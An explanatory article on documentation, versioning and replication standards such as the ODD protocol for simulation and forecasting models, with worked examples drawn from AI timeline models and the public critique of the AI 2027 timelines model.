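# Documentation, versioning and replication standards for simulation and forecasting models, and their use for AI timeline and takeoff models

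## What these models are and what can go wrong when they are revised

A simulation model is a set of rules, usually written as a computer program, that imitates how a process unfolds, such as how a fish stock changes under a quota or how an economy responds to a tax change. A forecasting model uses current knowledge to predict a future quantity or date. Many forecasts come from running a simulation forward, but some need little more than a trend line.

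Both kinds of model keep changing after publication. Their authors find mistakes, collect new data or replace an equation they no longer think is right, often without changing the model's name. Two people who cite "the model" a year apart may therefore be citing different programs with different answers. Ecologists, economists, climate scientists and software engineers have worked out rules for handling such changes. Those rules are hard to apply to models of advanced AI, because the best-known one changes several times a year and the events they forecast have not happened yet, so nobody can settle a dispute between versions by checking the outcome.

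An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and a takeoff model estimates how fast AI improves after that.

### A timeline model with three inputs

A very simple timeline model needs only three numbers. The first is today's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes with a stated success rate, often 50%. The second is the horizon's doubling time. The third is the horizon an AI would need to reach a milestone such as the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

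The forecast is then one line of arithmetic:

months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ today's horizon)

Suppose that today's horizon is 16 hours, the doubling time is 4 months and the milestone needs 2,048 hours, about one working year. The horizon must grow 128-fold, which takes seven doublings, so the milestone arrives in 28 months. These numbers are illustrative, but the doubling time and required horizon are close to those in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reduced the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one.

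The formula assumes that the doubling time is constant and that some particular horizon corresponds to the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call both assumptions huge weaknesses of the method, and they doubt that any finite horizon need correspond to an Automated Coder. Their preferred simple model has the same form but uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the milestone in May 2028.

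### From uncertain inputs to a distribution

Nobody knows any of these inputs exactly. A more honest version of the horizon model gives each one a range, and here three equally likely values will do:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Doubling time | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Required horizon | 512 hours | 2,048 hours | 32,768 hours |

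Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to calculate how such ranges affect the answer. The computer draws a random value for each input, applies the formula and stores the resulting date, then repeats this thousands of times. The stored dates form a distribution, and the share of runs that reach the milestone by a given date is the model's probability of reaching it by then. Using the same random seed, the starting number for the computer's random draws, makes the simulation repeatable.

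Real models draw from continuous distributions, but this example uses only three values per input, which gives 27 combinations. That is few enough to work out by hand what a very long simulation would converge on, provided the inputs vary independently. The results range from 12 to 96 months. Ten of the 27 fall within two years, a probability of 37%, and five take more than four years. These probabilities depend on the values in the table and don't account for anything the formula leaves out, such as a shortage of chips.

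### Four numbers that readers confuse

A model like this produces several numbers, any of which a reader could mistake for "the forecast". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes four of them.

The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. In the example, it is the second year from now, which accounts for nine of the 27 combinations, compared with six each for the third and fourth years.

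The median of the simulations is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone, which is 32 months in the example.

The 28 months in the original calculation is the output of a single run with every input set to its median.

The all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's own final estimate, after adjusting the model's output by judgement. No formula produces it.

The second and third differ even though both use medians. They would agree if only one input were uncertain, because the middle input would always give the middle date. With several uncertain inputs, the errors need not cancel, and here the high values lie further from the middle than the low ones do. The fast 3-month doubling time combined with the very long required horizon gives 33 months, and the slow 8-month doubling time combined with the short required horizon gives 40. Each pair has one favourable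 and one unfavourable input, yet both results are later than 28 months, and combinations like these raise the median of the simulations to 32. The four-month gap is modest, but the AI Futures Project warns that the gap is sometimes significant in its own models.

The mode comes earliest here because the distribution has a long tail on the late side. Published forecasts can have the same shape. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

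Judgement can then move the final figure earlier or later. In April 2025, two variants of the project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that could take over an AI company's coding. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the chance that the model was flawed or missing something. In January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the newer model's. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks, his median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he believed its takeoff was too slow.

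Anyone who compares the mode of an old version with the median-input result of a new one, as several newspapers did with this group's work, can therefore report a delay that never happened. In the three-input example, that comparison moves the forecast from the second year to the third even though the model hasn't changed.

### The main public models

Two older models now matter mainly as history. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and evolution as reference points. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added a loop in which partly automated research speeds up further progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, as described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

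Epoch AI's own model, GATE, followed in March 2025. It is a full simulation in which investment buys chips and pays for research, which increases the computation available for AI. More computation automates more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of that output is reinvested. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI presented the model as a first version, promised a follow-up technical paper and recommended reading the results qualitatively. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI adds that the predictions are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

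GATE does not seem to be under active revision. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists calibration against real-world data as unfinished work, and its plans for 2026 include a new interactive model of revenue and computing trends but no update to GATE. At the end of November 2026, the documentation still gave default values for the start of 2025. One of the most influential defaults is the computation needed to train an AI that can automate every task. Its value, 10^36.5 arithmetic operations with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, comes from Cotra's 2020 report. Newer models can keep using old estimates in this way, and a correction to the original would not reach GATE until somebody changed the default by hand.

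Of these models, only the AI Futures Model is in active development, and it covers both timelines and takeoff. Its maintainer, the AI Futures Project, is a small research group funded by donations and grants. The group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025 together with an earlier timelines model. It released the AI Futures Model that December and updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026.

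### What a revision can change

The three-input model is small enough to show how much can happen behind an unchanged name. Start again from 28 months.

New tests might put today's horizon at 32 hours instead of 16, which removes one doubling and shortens the forecast to 24 months. Alternatively, the modelers might assume that each doubling will take 10% less time than the one before, which gives 21 months without any new data. Or they might adopt a more demanding milestone of 32,768 hours and get 44 months. That forecast is for a different milestone from the others, though in a headline it would look like a delay.

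A forecast can also change because someone corrects a mistake in the code. If a programmer had converted "one year of work" into 8,760 hours, the number of clock hours in a year rather than working hours, the program would have given about 36 months all along. Correcting the error would bring the forecast forward by eight months, even though nothing in the world had changed.

Changes can also offset each other. If a release corrects today's horizon to 32 hours and raises the required horizon to 4,096 hours, the answer is still seven doublings, or 28 months. A reader who looks only at the headline date would conclude that nothing had changed.

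In practice, several of these changes happen together. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, which he attributes partly to corrections to the model and partly to new evidence. Without a separate record of each change, an outsider cannot tell how much of the two-year shift came from the corrections and how much from the evidence.

### Checking a forecast that has not come due

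Three kinds of check are available before the date arrives, and they test different things.

Reproduction means getting the published results from the original code and data. With the same random seed and software, the numbers should match; with a different seed, they should agree to within sampling noise. A successful reproduction shows that the published figures came from that program, but not that the program is right. For example, a program with the clock-hours mistake would give 36 months every time.

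Reimplementation means rebuilding the model from its written description, without the original code. Someone who read "one year of work" and wrote a fresh program would probably get 28 months, notice the mismatch and find the error. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, as a test with GATE shows. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave the AI coding tool Claude Code the GATE paper, the original web page with its documentation, the parameter ranges and descriptions of the graphs. Claude Code built a working website, but many of its predictions differed vastly from the official ones, and growth in world output was far too low. Ho attributed this to a faulty rebuild. That is plausible, because GATE has more than forty parameters and a numerically unstable solution method, but the result alone does not rule out gaps in the description.

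That test dates from February 2026, and AI tools have improved since. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models scored 65% on average on a wider collection of Epoch's everyday tasks. Independent rebuilds may soon cost much less.

A robustness check measures how far a model's answer moves when an assumption changes. Some checks are meant to catch numerical problems. Epoch AI, for example, advises users who get a strange result from GATE to alter the parameters slightly and see whether the output jumps. More often, the aim is to find which assumption the forecast depends on most. If each doubling in the three-input model takes 10% longer than the last, instead of 10% less, the answer rises from 21 months to 38. One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters is of this kind, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation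 in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing it could shift the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, offered an eight-parameter alternative partly for this reason.

A forecast can pass robustness checks and still be wrong. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead set the requirement for an Automated Coder in three ways, by time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, and got similar dates. They took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a METR report that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of the August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed that high or higher in November. The three methods varied one part of the model and shared most of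 the rest, so their agreement did not protect against an error in the shared part.

That episode also shows that evidence about accuracy can arrive before the main forecast date, because models and scenarios often imply near-term predictions that people can score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. Such scores can count for or against a model, but they cannot prove that its final date is right. They also mean little unless a fixed copy of the original prediction survives.

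### The work involved

Anyone who publishes a model of this sort has several jobs, most of which recur with each release. They have to describe the model in writing well enough for a stranger to rebuild it, compare that description with the code, and package the code and data so that other people can rerun them. When they change the model, they have to record what they changed and separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of new methods. Each release needs a version number and an archived copy that others can cite. Finally, somebody outside the team has to check the work.

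## Describing a model so that others can rebuild it: the ODD protocol

The most common format for describing an agent-based model is the ODD protocol, short for "Overview, Design concepts, Details". An agent-based model simulates individuals, such as trout or households, that each follow their own rules, to see what the whole population does. Such models spread through ecology in the 1990s and the social sciences from about 2000. Equations can describe a conventional mathematical model completely, but an agent-based model also contains decision rules, exceptions and a particular order of events. Early descriptions had no standard place for these, so readers didn't know where to look, and many left out too much for anyone to rebuild the model.

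In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and 27 co-authors proposed the ODD protocol, a standard order for the information in a model description. A smaller group revised it in 2010, after more than 50 publications had used it. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version. By November 2019 the original article had 2,258 citations on Google Scholar. However, the share of agent-based papers that cite the protocol had grown significantly only in the life sciences, and the overall share had barely changed since 2011.

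### The seven elements

An ODD description has seven numbered parts in a fixed order, and the first three outline the whole model. One rule applies throughout: "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." People who have worked on a model for years tend to describe the version in their heads, which is simpler than the program. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm 2020) explains what belongs in each part and what mistakes authors make.

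The description opens with *purpose and patterns*. The author states the model's question specifically enough for a reader to judge whether the model answers it, and lists the real-world patterns used to judge whether the model is realistic enough. It isn't enough to write that the model "explores" or "investigates" something. Undefined terms are a less obvious fault. If a model predicts how public policy affects a community's vulnerability to flooding, for example, "vulnerability" could mean drownings, travel delays or damage to property. Authors should also report expected patterns that the model failed to reproduce, because a list compiled afterwards from its successes is poor evidence that it is realistic.

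Under *entities, state variables and scales*, the author lists what exists in the model. Entities are the things it represents, such as fish or grid cells. State variables are the quantities that distinguish one entity from another or change during a run, such as a fish's weight. Grimm suggests identifying them by asking what is the least you would have to save to restart a stopped program from exactly the same point. Authors often mistakenly include parameters here, which are the constants in the model's equations. Scales are the length of a time step, the period a run covers and, in a spatial model, the size of the cells and of the whole area.

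*Process overview and scheduling* covers what happens in each time step, in what order, and when each variable changes. The order can change the result. For example, two animals may reach a cell with enough food for one. If they act in turn, one eats and the other goes hungry. If the program subtracts the food only after both have acted, both eat. The sentence "animals eat the food in their cell" is a poor entry because it fits either program, and a flow chart alone is rarely enough either.

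The *design concepts* explain how the developers thought about the model, though a programmer could rebuild it without them. There are 11: basic principles, emergence, adaptation, objectives, learning, prediction, sensing, interaction, stochasticity, collectives and observation. Most concern the agents' behaviour, such as what they can sense and whether they learn. Under emergence, the author states which results arise from that behaviour and which the rules impose. For example, a model that draws each person's age at marriage from observed marriage rates will reproduce those rates without explaining them. Stochasticity covers the use of random numbers, and observation covers which outputs the author collected and how. If a concept plays no part, the author should say so to show that it wasn't forgotten.

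*Initialization* describes how the model is set up when a run begins, including how many entities there are, what values their variables have and whether these differ between scenarios. "Agents start with different amounts of energy" is a poor entry because it doesn't specify the distribution.

*Input data* covers only outside information that changes during a run and that the model can't affect, such as a record of daily rainfall. The entry shouldn't list every file that the program reads at the start. If the data came from another model, the entry should explain how the author generated them.

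Everything else a programmer needs goes under *submodels*: the full equations, algorithms and parameters. A table gives each parameter's meaning, units, default value and range, and the source of the value, such as the literature, an experiment or expert opinion. An entry is poor if it gives an equation without values or a value without a source. Grimm recommends that authors rebuild their main submodels from their own text, for instance in a spreadsheet, to test both the text and the program. Doing so would probably have caught the earlier clock-hours mistake before publication.

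### What changed in 2020

Earlier versions of ODD didn't make clear whether authors should explain their choices. Each element now has an optional section for the rationale, which helps readers distinguish choices based on evidence from arbitrary ones.

The 2020 revision also connects the text to the code. The simplest method is to use the same names for variables and procedures in both, and to put the text's equation numbers in the program's comments. A table can list the file and function that implement each part of the description. For BEEHAVE, a model of honeybee colonies, the text and code are in a single file with hyperlinks between them.

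Full descriptions usually take 5 or 10 pages, and those of very complex models more than 30 or 40, so many appear in a journal's supplementary material. *Summary ODD* (Grimm, 2020) provides a template with standard phrases for a shorter description in the main article. Authors write the full description first, then condense the three overview elements into a short narrative and add only the design concepts and submodels that readers need to follow the results. A submodel that takes 10 pages or more can have its own reduced ODD description.

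The most useful addition for a model that keeps changing is the "delta-ODD", which lists the elements that differ from the previous version and gives new text only for those. This works only if every reader can easily get the original description. Otherwise, Grimm and colleagues advise copying the old text with credit and marking what is new or deleted, for example by colour. They also suggest publishing each description under a licence that permits this.

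Suppose the three-input timeline model is revised so that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, instead of taking a constant time. The doubling time now changes during a run, so it becomes a state variable with a starting value rather than a parameter. The schedule gains a step, the growth equation changes, and the basic principle is no longer exponential growth. Although the edit to the program is small, the delta-ODD would list changes to five of the seven elements. The purpose stays the same, so a reader knows that the old and new dates refer to the same event. If the revision had instead adopted a more demanding milestone, the purpose entry would have changed, and a reader would know that the later date referred to a different event rather than a delay.

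A delta-ODD may not show a correction to the code. If the description always said "working hours" but the program used clock hours, fixing the program moves the forecast by eight months without changing the description. A reader of the sixth version would also have to apply five sets of changes in order. For a model with several releases a year, it is safer to provide a complete description of each release with the changes marked.

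### Evidence that it helps

A standard format does not ensure that authors describe their models fully. *VISA* (He, 2026) summarizes two surveys of published descriptions. Müller and colleagues observed in 2014 that many remained incomplete even though ODD was available. Angus and Hassani-Mahmooei found that a significant proportion of the papers they examined from the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, published from 2001 to 2012, lacked the information needed to rebuild the model. Both surveys predate the 2020 guidance, so they don't show whether it led to more complete descriptions.

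A more direct test is to rebuild models. *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2009 exercise with 18 fairly simple models. Researchers who had not helped develop a model rewrote its description in ODD form, programmed it in NetLogo (a free platform for agent-based modeling), and tried to reproduce at least one main result. Most were experienced modelers, but they had little or no experience with ODD or NetLogo. The rebuilds took 2 to 12 days each, with a mean of 5.

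The article's text counts 15 successes, while its model-by-model list has 14. Sorting that list by whether the replicators found gaps in the original description gives this result:

| Original description | Main result reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps noted (10 models) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaps noted (8 models) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The most common gaps were missing equations or rules, followed by missing parameter values. The pattern suggests that complete descriptions matter a lot, although people whose rebuild failed had more reason to look for gaps. The evidence for ODD itself is weaker. The replicators wrote the ODD texts themselves, so they used the protocol as a checklist for reading someone else's description. They also worked in or with Grimm's department, and no comparison group tried to rebuild the same models without ODD.

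Complex models are much harder to rebuild. Rebuilding a detailed trout model in NetLogo took about six months. In a 2017 attempt that Grimm and colleagues discuss, Donkin and colleagues could not match the results of a fairly complex model at any level. They then rebuilt their own NetLogo version on another platform and could not match that either, which they attributed to the different programming styles the platforms require.

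Language models can repeat such tests with little effort. In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave language models the complete ODD text of a predator-prey model designed as a reference for replication, and asked for a Python program. The language models had no web access. The researchers ran each working program 30 times with each of two parameter sets and compared its output statistically with that of the original model.

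The results cover six attempts by each of 16 language models, or 96 in all. Thirty-five programs ran to the end and produced output in the right format, but only 20 matched the original. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all six attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four, while ten of the language models never succeeded. Three programs matched under one set of parameters but clearly failed under the other, so agreement on a single headline result is weak evidence that a rebuild is correct.

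GPT-4.1's results suggest that the ODD description contained enough information and that the other failures came mostly from the language models. However, the predator-prey model dates from 2015, so it may have been in GPT-4.1's training data. The study also didn't include a description in another format, so it can't show that ODD works better than ordinary prose.

The language models in that test were released between July 2024 and May 2025, and today's are far stronger. An author could now give a draft description to several current models and compare the programs they write. Where the programs implement the description differently, the text is probably ambiguous. Matching programs are weaker evidence that the text is complete, because a capable language model may fill a gap by guessing correctly.

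Modellers may document a detail more fully when a standard has a place for it. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, checked 28 simulations whose agents are language models and judged that the published material left 77% of the details about building prompts and interpreting outputs at least partly unspecified. On their scale from 0 to 2, details covered by existing conventions averaged 1.68, while those with no standard place averaged 0.69. A heading may prompt modellers to write something under it, but the neglected details may also be harder to describe. Only one person did the scoring.

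Downes and colleagues also rebuilt a game in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points for matching. In the original, each language model predicts a player's choice as an outside observer. The original paper states this, but a reader could easily miss it. When the rebuild addressed the language model as a player instead, the share of runs that settled on one particular letter rose from 35% to 100%, with 20 runs of each version. The rebuild used a different language model from the original, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Even so, a description can fail despite including a crucial detail if readers overlook it.

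### Objections to the protocol

The most common complaint about ODD is that its descriptions are too long. Grimm and colleagues reply that they are long mainly because they are complete, and that readers who want less detail can use the summary version. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, since they also acknowledge that reviewers may not read supplementary material carefully.

A model needs a written description even if its code is public, because testing a program requires an independent statement of what it should do. If the code uses clock hours by mistake, a reader can't tell from the code alone that this is an error. Code can also be hard to read, and its behaviour may depend on software libraries that the reader doesn't have. Some modelers still regard a long description as unnecessary, because only the code shows exactly what the program does. Keeping both also means that each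 revision has to update the text as well as the program, or the two will no longer match.

Another criticism of ODD is that prose is too ambiguous. One proposal would replace most of it with eight linked tables of symbols, which a computer can check against 19 consistency rules, including one on whether the schedule covers the model's functions. In the proposer's own tests, Python versions of two NetLogo models, rebuilt from such tables, reproduced the originals' main qualitative results. A third model passed all the checks but couldn't be reproduced because it relied on a proprietary library and unavailable data. No controlled study has yet compared the tables with ODD. Grimm and colleagues prefer plain language because writing it forces modelers to understand what they have built. For a forecasting model, tables suit the parameters and equations, but the purpose and rationale need prose.

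Most of ODD also applies to models without agents. The most important objection to using it for AI forecasting is that it was made for models with agents, but the parts specific to agents are all among the design concepts. Researchers have already used the protocol for models that consist entirely of differential equations.

### TRACE and STRESS

ODD describes a model but not the experiments run with it. The 2020 update to the protocol discusses adding these but concludes that they need separate treatment. This is a serious omission for a Monte Carlo forecast, because a reader also needs the number of runs, the random seed and the exact settings behind each published figure.

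A TRACE document contains the ODD description and a record of how the authors developed the model, chose its parameters, tested it and analysed its results. TRACE is short for "TRAnsparent and Comprehensive model Evaludation", where "evaludation" combines "evaluation" and "validation". The document is a supplement for people who want to examine the model closely.

The STRESS guidelines (Monks et al., 2019) are a checklist for reporting simulation studies. They come from work on discrete-event simulation, where changes happen at particular moments, such as when a customer joins a queue. Authors can use the checklist to look for omissions, but unlike ODD, it doesn't give readers a common narrative order.

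### An ODD description of a timeline model

The three-input model is small enough for its ODD description to fit in a table:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Predict when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone. Started from an earlier year's time horizon, the model should reproduce the horizons measured since. |
| Entities, state variables and scales | One entity, the leading AI system. One state variable, its 50% time horizon in working hours. Time is continuous, in months. No space. |
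| Process overview and scheduling | The horizon doubles at a fixed interval until it reaches the required value, which ends the run. |
| Design concepts | Basic principle: exponential growth. Stochasticity: the program draws each of the three inputs once per run, independently. Observation: the program stores the months until the milestone and reports their median. The other eight concepts play no part. |
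| Initialization | Horizon of 8, 16 or 32 hours, with equal probability. |
| Input data | None. |
| Submodels | Months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ today's horizon). Doubling time of 3, 4 or 8 months; required horizon of 512, 2,048 or 32,768 hours; equal probabilities. |

Most of the design concepts are empty because nothing in the model senses, learns or adapts. The input data element is also empty, but if a model used an outside projection of future chip supply, that projection would go there. The remaining elements apply without difficulty.

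The word "independently" under stochasticity is easy to leave out. If low values of the doubling time always came with low values of the required horizon, and high with high, the ranges would be the same, but the probability that the milestone takes more than four years would rise from 19% to 33%. Someone who rebuilt the model from the ranges alone would have to guess whether to draw the two values independently.

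The purpose entry is still too vague for a forecast. The Automated Coder milestone depends on a choice between human engineers and AI that no company is likely to face. The description therefore has to specify what evidence would show whether the milestone has been reached, such as a survey of engineers at named companies, and who would judge that evidence. It should also specify whether a system counts if a company uses it only internally. Under ODD's guidance, authors should define their terms, but a forecast needs a definition precise enough for outsiders to agree on the date when the event occurred.

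The program stops when the horizon reaches a certain number of hours, a threshold that stands in for the event itself. The description should therefore give both the event and the threshold, and explain the reason for equating them. Otherwise a reader may not notice one of the model's weakest assumptions.

The sources of the inputs also need more detail than ODD usually calls for. A source column would show that a default comes from an old report, as GATE's estimate of training computation does. But "expert opinion" is too brief an entry for a number that could move the forecast by years, such as Kokotajlo's median of 20 for the coding uplift at the milestone. The table should record who made each estimate and when, the exact question they were asked and the evidence they used. It should also record whether they had already seen the date the model would produce, since a forecaster who has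 seen it can adjust an input, even unintentionally, until the answer looks right.

The all-things-considered forecast needs its own entry outside the seven elements, because nobody could recover it by rebuilding the model. The entry should give the size of the adjustment to the model's output and the reasons for it.

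## Comparing the description with the code: the April 2025 AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* came with public code and a long prose write-up that had almost no equations. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique based on comparing the roughly 300 lines of code with the text. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answered it point by point that December. Some of the faults at issue were mismatches between the text and the code. Others were assumptions present in both, which better documentation would have made easier to see but would not have fixed.

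### Two methods for one milestone

Both methods forecast when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, even if the company has not released it. According to *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

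The simpler method, time horizon extension, resembles the three-input model. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 10 years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Both used a median of 4.5 months for the first doubling. The program adds about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research, and subtracts about a month because companies' internal models are ahead of their released ones.

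The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. It takes the predicted date when AI will score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, then runs a shorter horizon calculation and adds six more gaps, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. A forecaster estimates each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's medians were 18 months for the horizon step and 24.5 months in total for the six gaps. He gave this method more weight, but most of the dispute concerns the simpler one.

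### What "10% less time" implies

Lifland gave a 45% probability to doublings that always take the same time, 45% to doublings that get shorter ("superexponential" growth), and 10% to doublings that get longer. The write-up defines the superexponential case as one where "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". It doesn't include the equation that follows from this, but deriving it takes only a few lines.

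Call the first doubling time T₀ and let r = 0.9. The second doubling takes rT₀, the third r²T₀, and so on, so the time for n doublings is

S = T₀(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and last, which leaves S − rS = T₀(1 − rⁿ). Therefore

S = T₀(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and S approaches T₀ ÷ (1 − r), which is 45 months when T₀ = 4.5 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the 45 months after March 2025, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. This limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one.

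The effect is easiest to see with numbers:

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic's 1.5 months) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland's 10 years) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

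Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant but only 8 if it shrinks. Starting from an absurd 15 nanoseconds adds more than 13 years with a constant doubling time and 8 months with a shrinking one. These figures assume the 2024 pace of progress, and the model's research speedups make the calendar dates earlier. When a reader whom titotal cites ran the program with the 15-nanosecond start, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

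Solving the equation for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months this divides by zero, and after that it has no real-number answer. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number. This never happens in the program, because it calculates the time needed to reach a horizon rather than the horizon at a given time.

The 10% reduction per doubling was fixed, but the first doubling time varied between runs, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, so the limit varied too. In a tenth of the superexponential runs the limit was 25 months or less, so the horizon would pass any length by about April 2027, even before any speedup.

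An equation that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation over a short span, but this one had to cover a long span because Lifland's range for the requirement extended to 1,200 years. A careful reader could have derived the limit from the write-up, but running the code wasn't enough to reveal it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one person recalls setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing how strange the curve was.

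### Mismatches between the text, the graph and the code

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores over time, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. But the program contains neither the scores nor the curve. It draws the date the score reaches 1.5 from a range that each forecaster set by hand. Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's runs from August 2025 to November 2026.

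At first titotal called this a falsehood and wrote that the write-up left out the parameter. That was a mistake. The ranges are in a table below the curve, including in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the text without the later corrections. titotal apologised but kept the narrower complaint that the text implied the curve fed the simulation. The AI Futures Project replied that a single curve could not have produced different dates for different forecasters. That is a fair point, but the text still didn't explain the ranges. Its only stated reason for departing from the curve was that nobody had reported a new record in early 2025, so the curve probably rose too fast. This would justify a later date than the curve's, but the middle of Jurkovic's range, around the start of 2026, is no later.

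The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2.0. When titotal let the software choose the maximum, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already, so AI would never reach 1.5. The authors' assumption is more plausible than a maximum near the best AI score of about 0.6, because a tenth of human attempts had scored above roughly 1.2. However, their claim that changing the maximum "doesn't change the forecast much" was true only of the values they had tried, and they have since added that qualification.

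The graph of rising time horizons on the *AI 2027* website was a more serious problem, because the simulation had not produced it. The curve bent upwards towards 2027, and members of the team shared versions of it widely. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 30 months at 15%, compared with 45 months at 10%. titotal measured the time between doublings on the plotted curve and found that it didn't match the caption either. The authors later traced this to the plotting code, which had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a trajectory from the model but ran out of time.

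Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, then plotted new AI results on this graph and described them as consistent with the prediction, though Kokotajlo said it was too early to tell. The AI Futures Project argues that the mistake understated its case. In 2025 the graph's curve ran above the model's central trajectory, so the same results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if plotted against the real model. This argument is right about the speed of AI progress, but the results couldn't confirm the model's prediction because nobody had plotted it.

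### An error that matched the text

Comparing the text with the code would not have caught the most consequential error titotal found. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI assistance multiplies the speed of the algorithmic half by m, so the overall pace is (m + 1) ÷ 2. With Lifland's medians, m rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

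Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the rate "goes up exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate", and the program implemented this. Halfway through, the rate m was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. But Lifland had intended the *extra* speed, m − 1, to grow exponentially, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. A milestone that needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace takes about 31 calendar months under the coded formula and 39 under the intended one. In the full simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic found that the correction delayed the median by about 9 months.

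titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. With the same 60-month requirement, the coded value of m falls below 1 less than three months of progress before the start date. AI tools would then have been slowing research down, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal blamed the choice of equation, and the authors traced it to a slip in the code. The corrected formula cannot fall below 1. It also agrees reasonably well with six people's estimates of how much earlier AI systems had sped up research, which the authors collected before looking at the new curve.

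The treatment of speedups still mattered after the correction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the April model, puts full coding automation about three to five years later, in large part because it assumes smaller speedups before that point.

### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project conceded the speedup error, the misleading graph and its failure to test the model against the past. It also withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic had based that argument on companies now releasing models sooner after training them, but allowing for this makes past progress look slower, not faster. The group basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, blamed a lack of time and dropped it from the next model.

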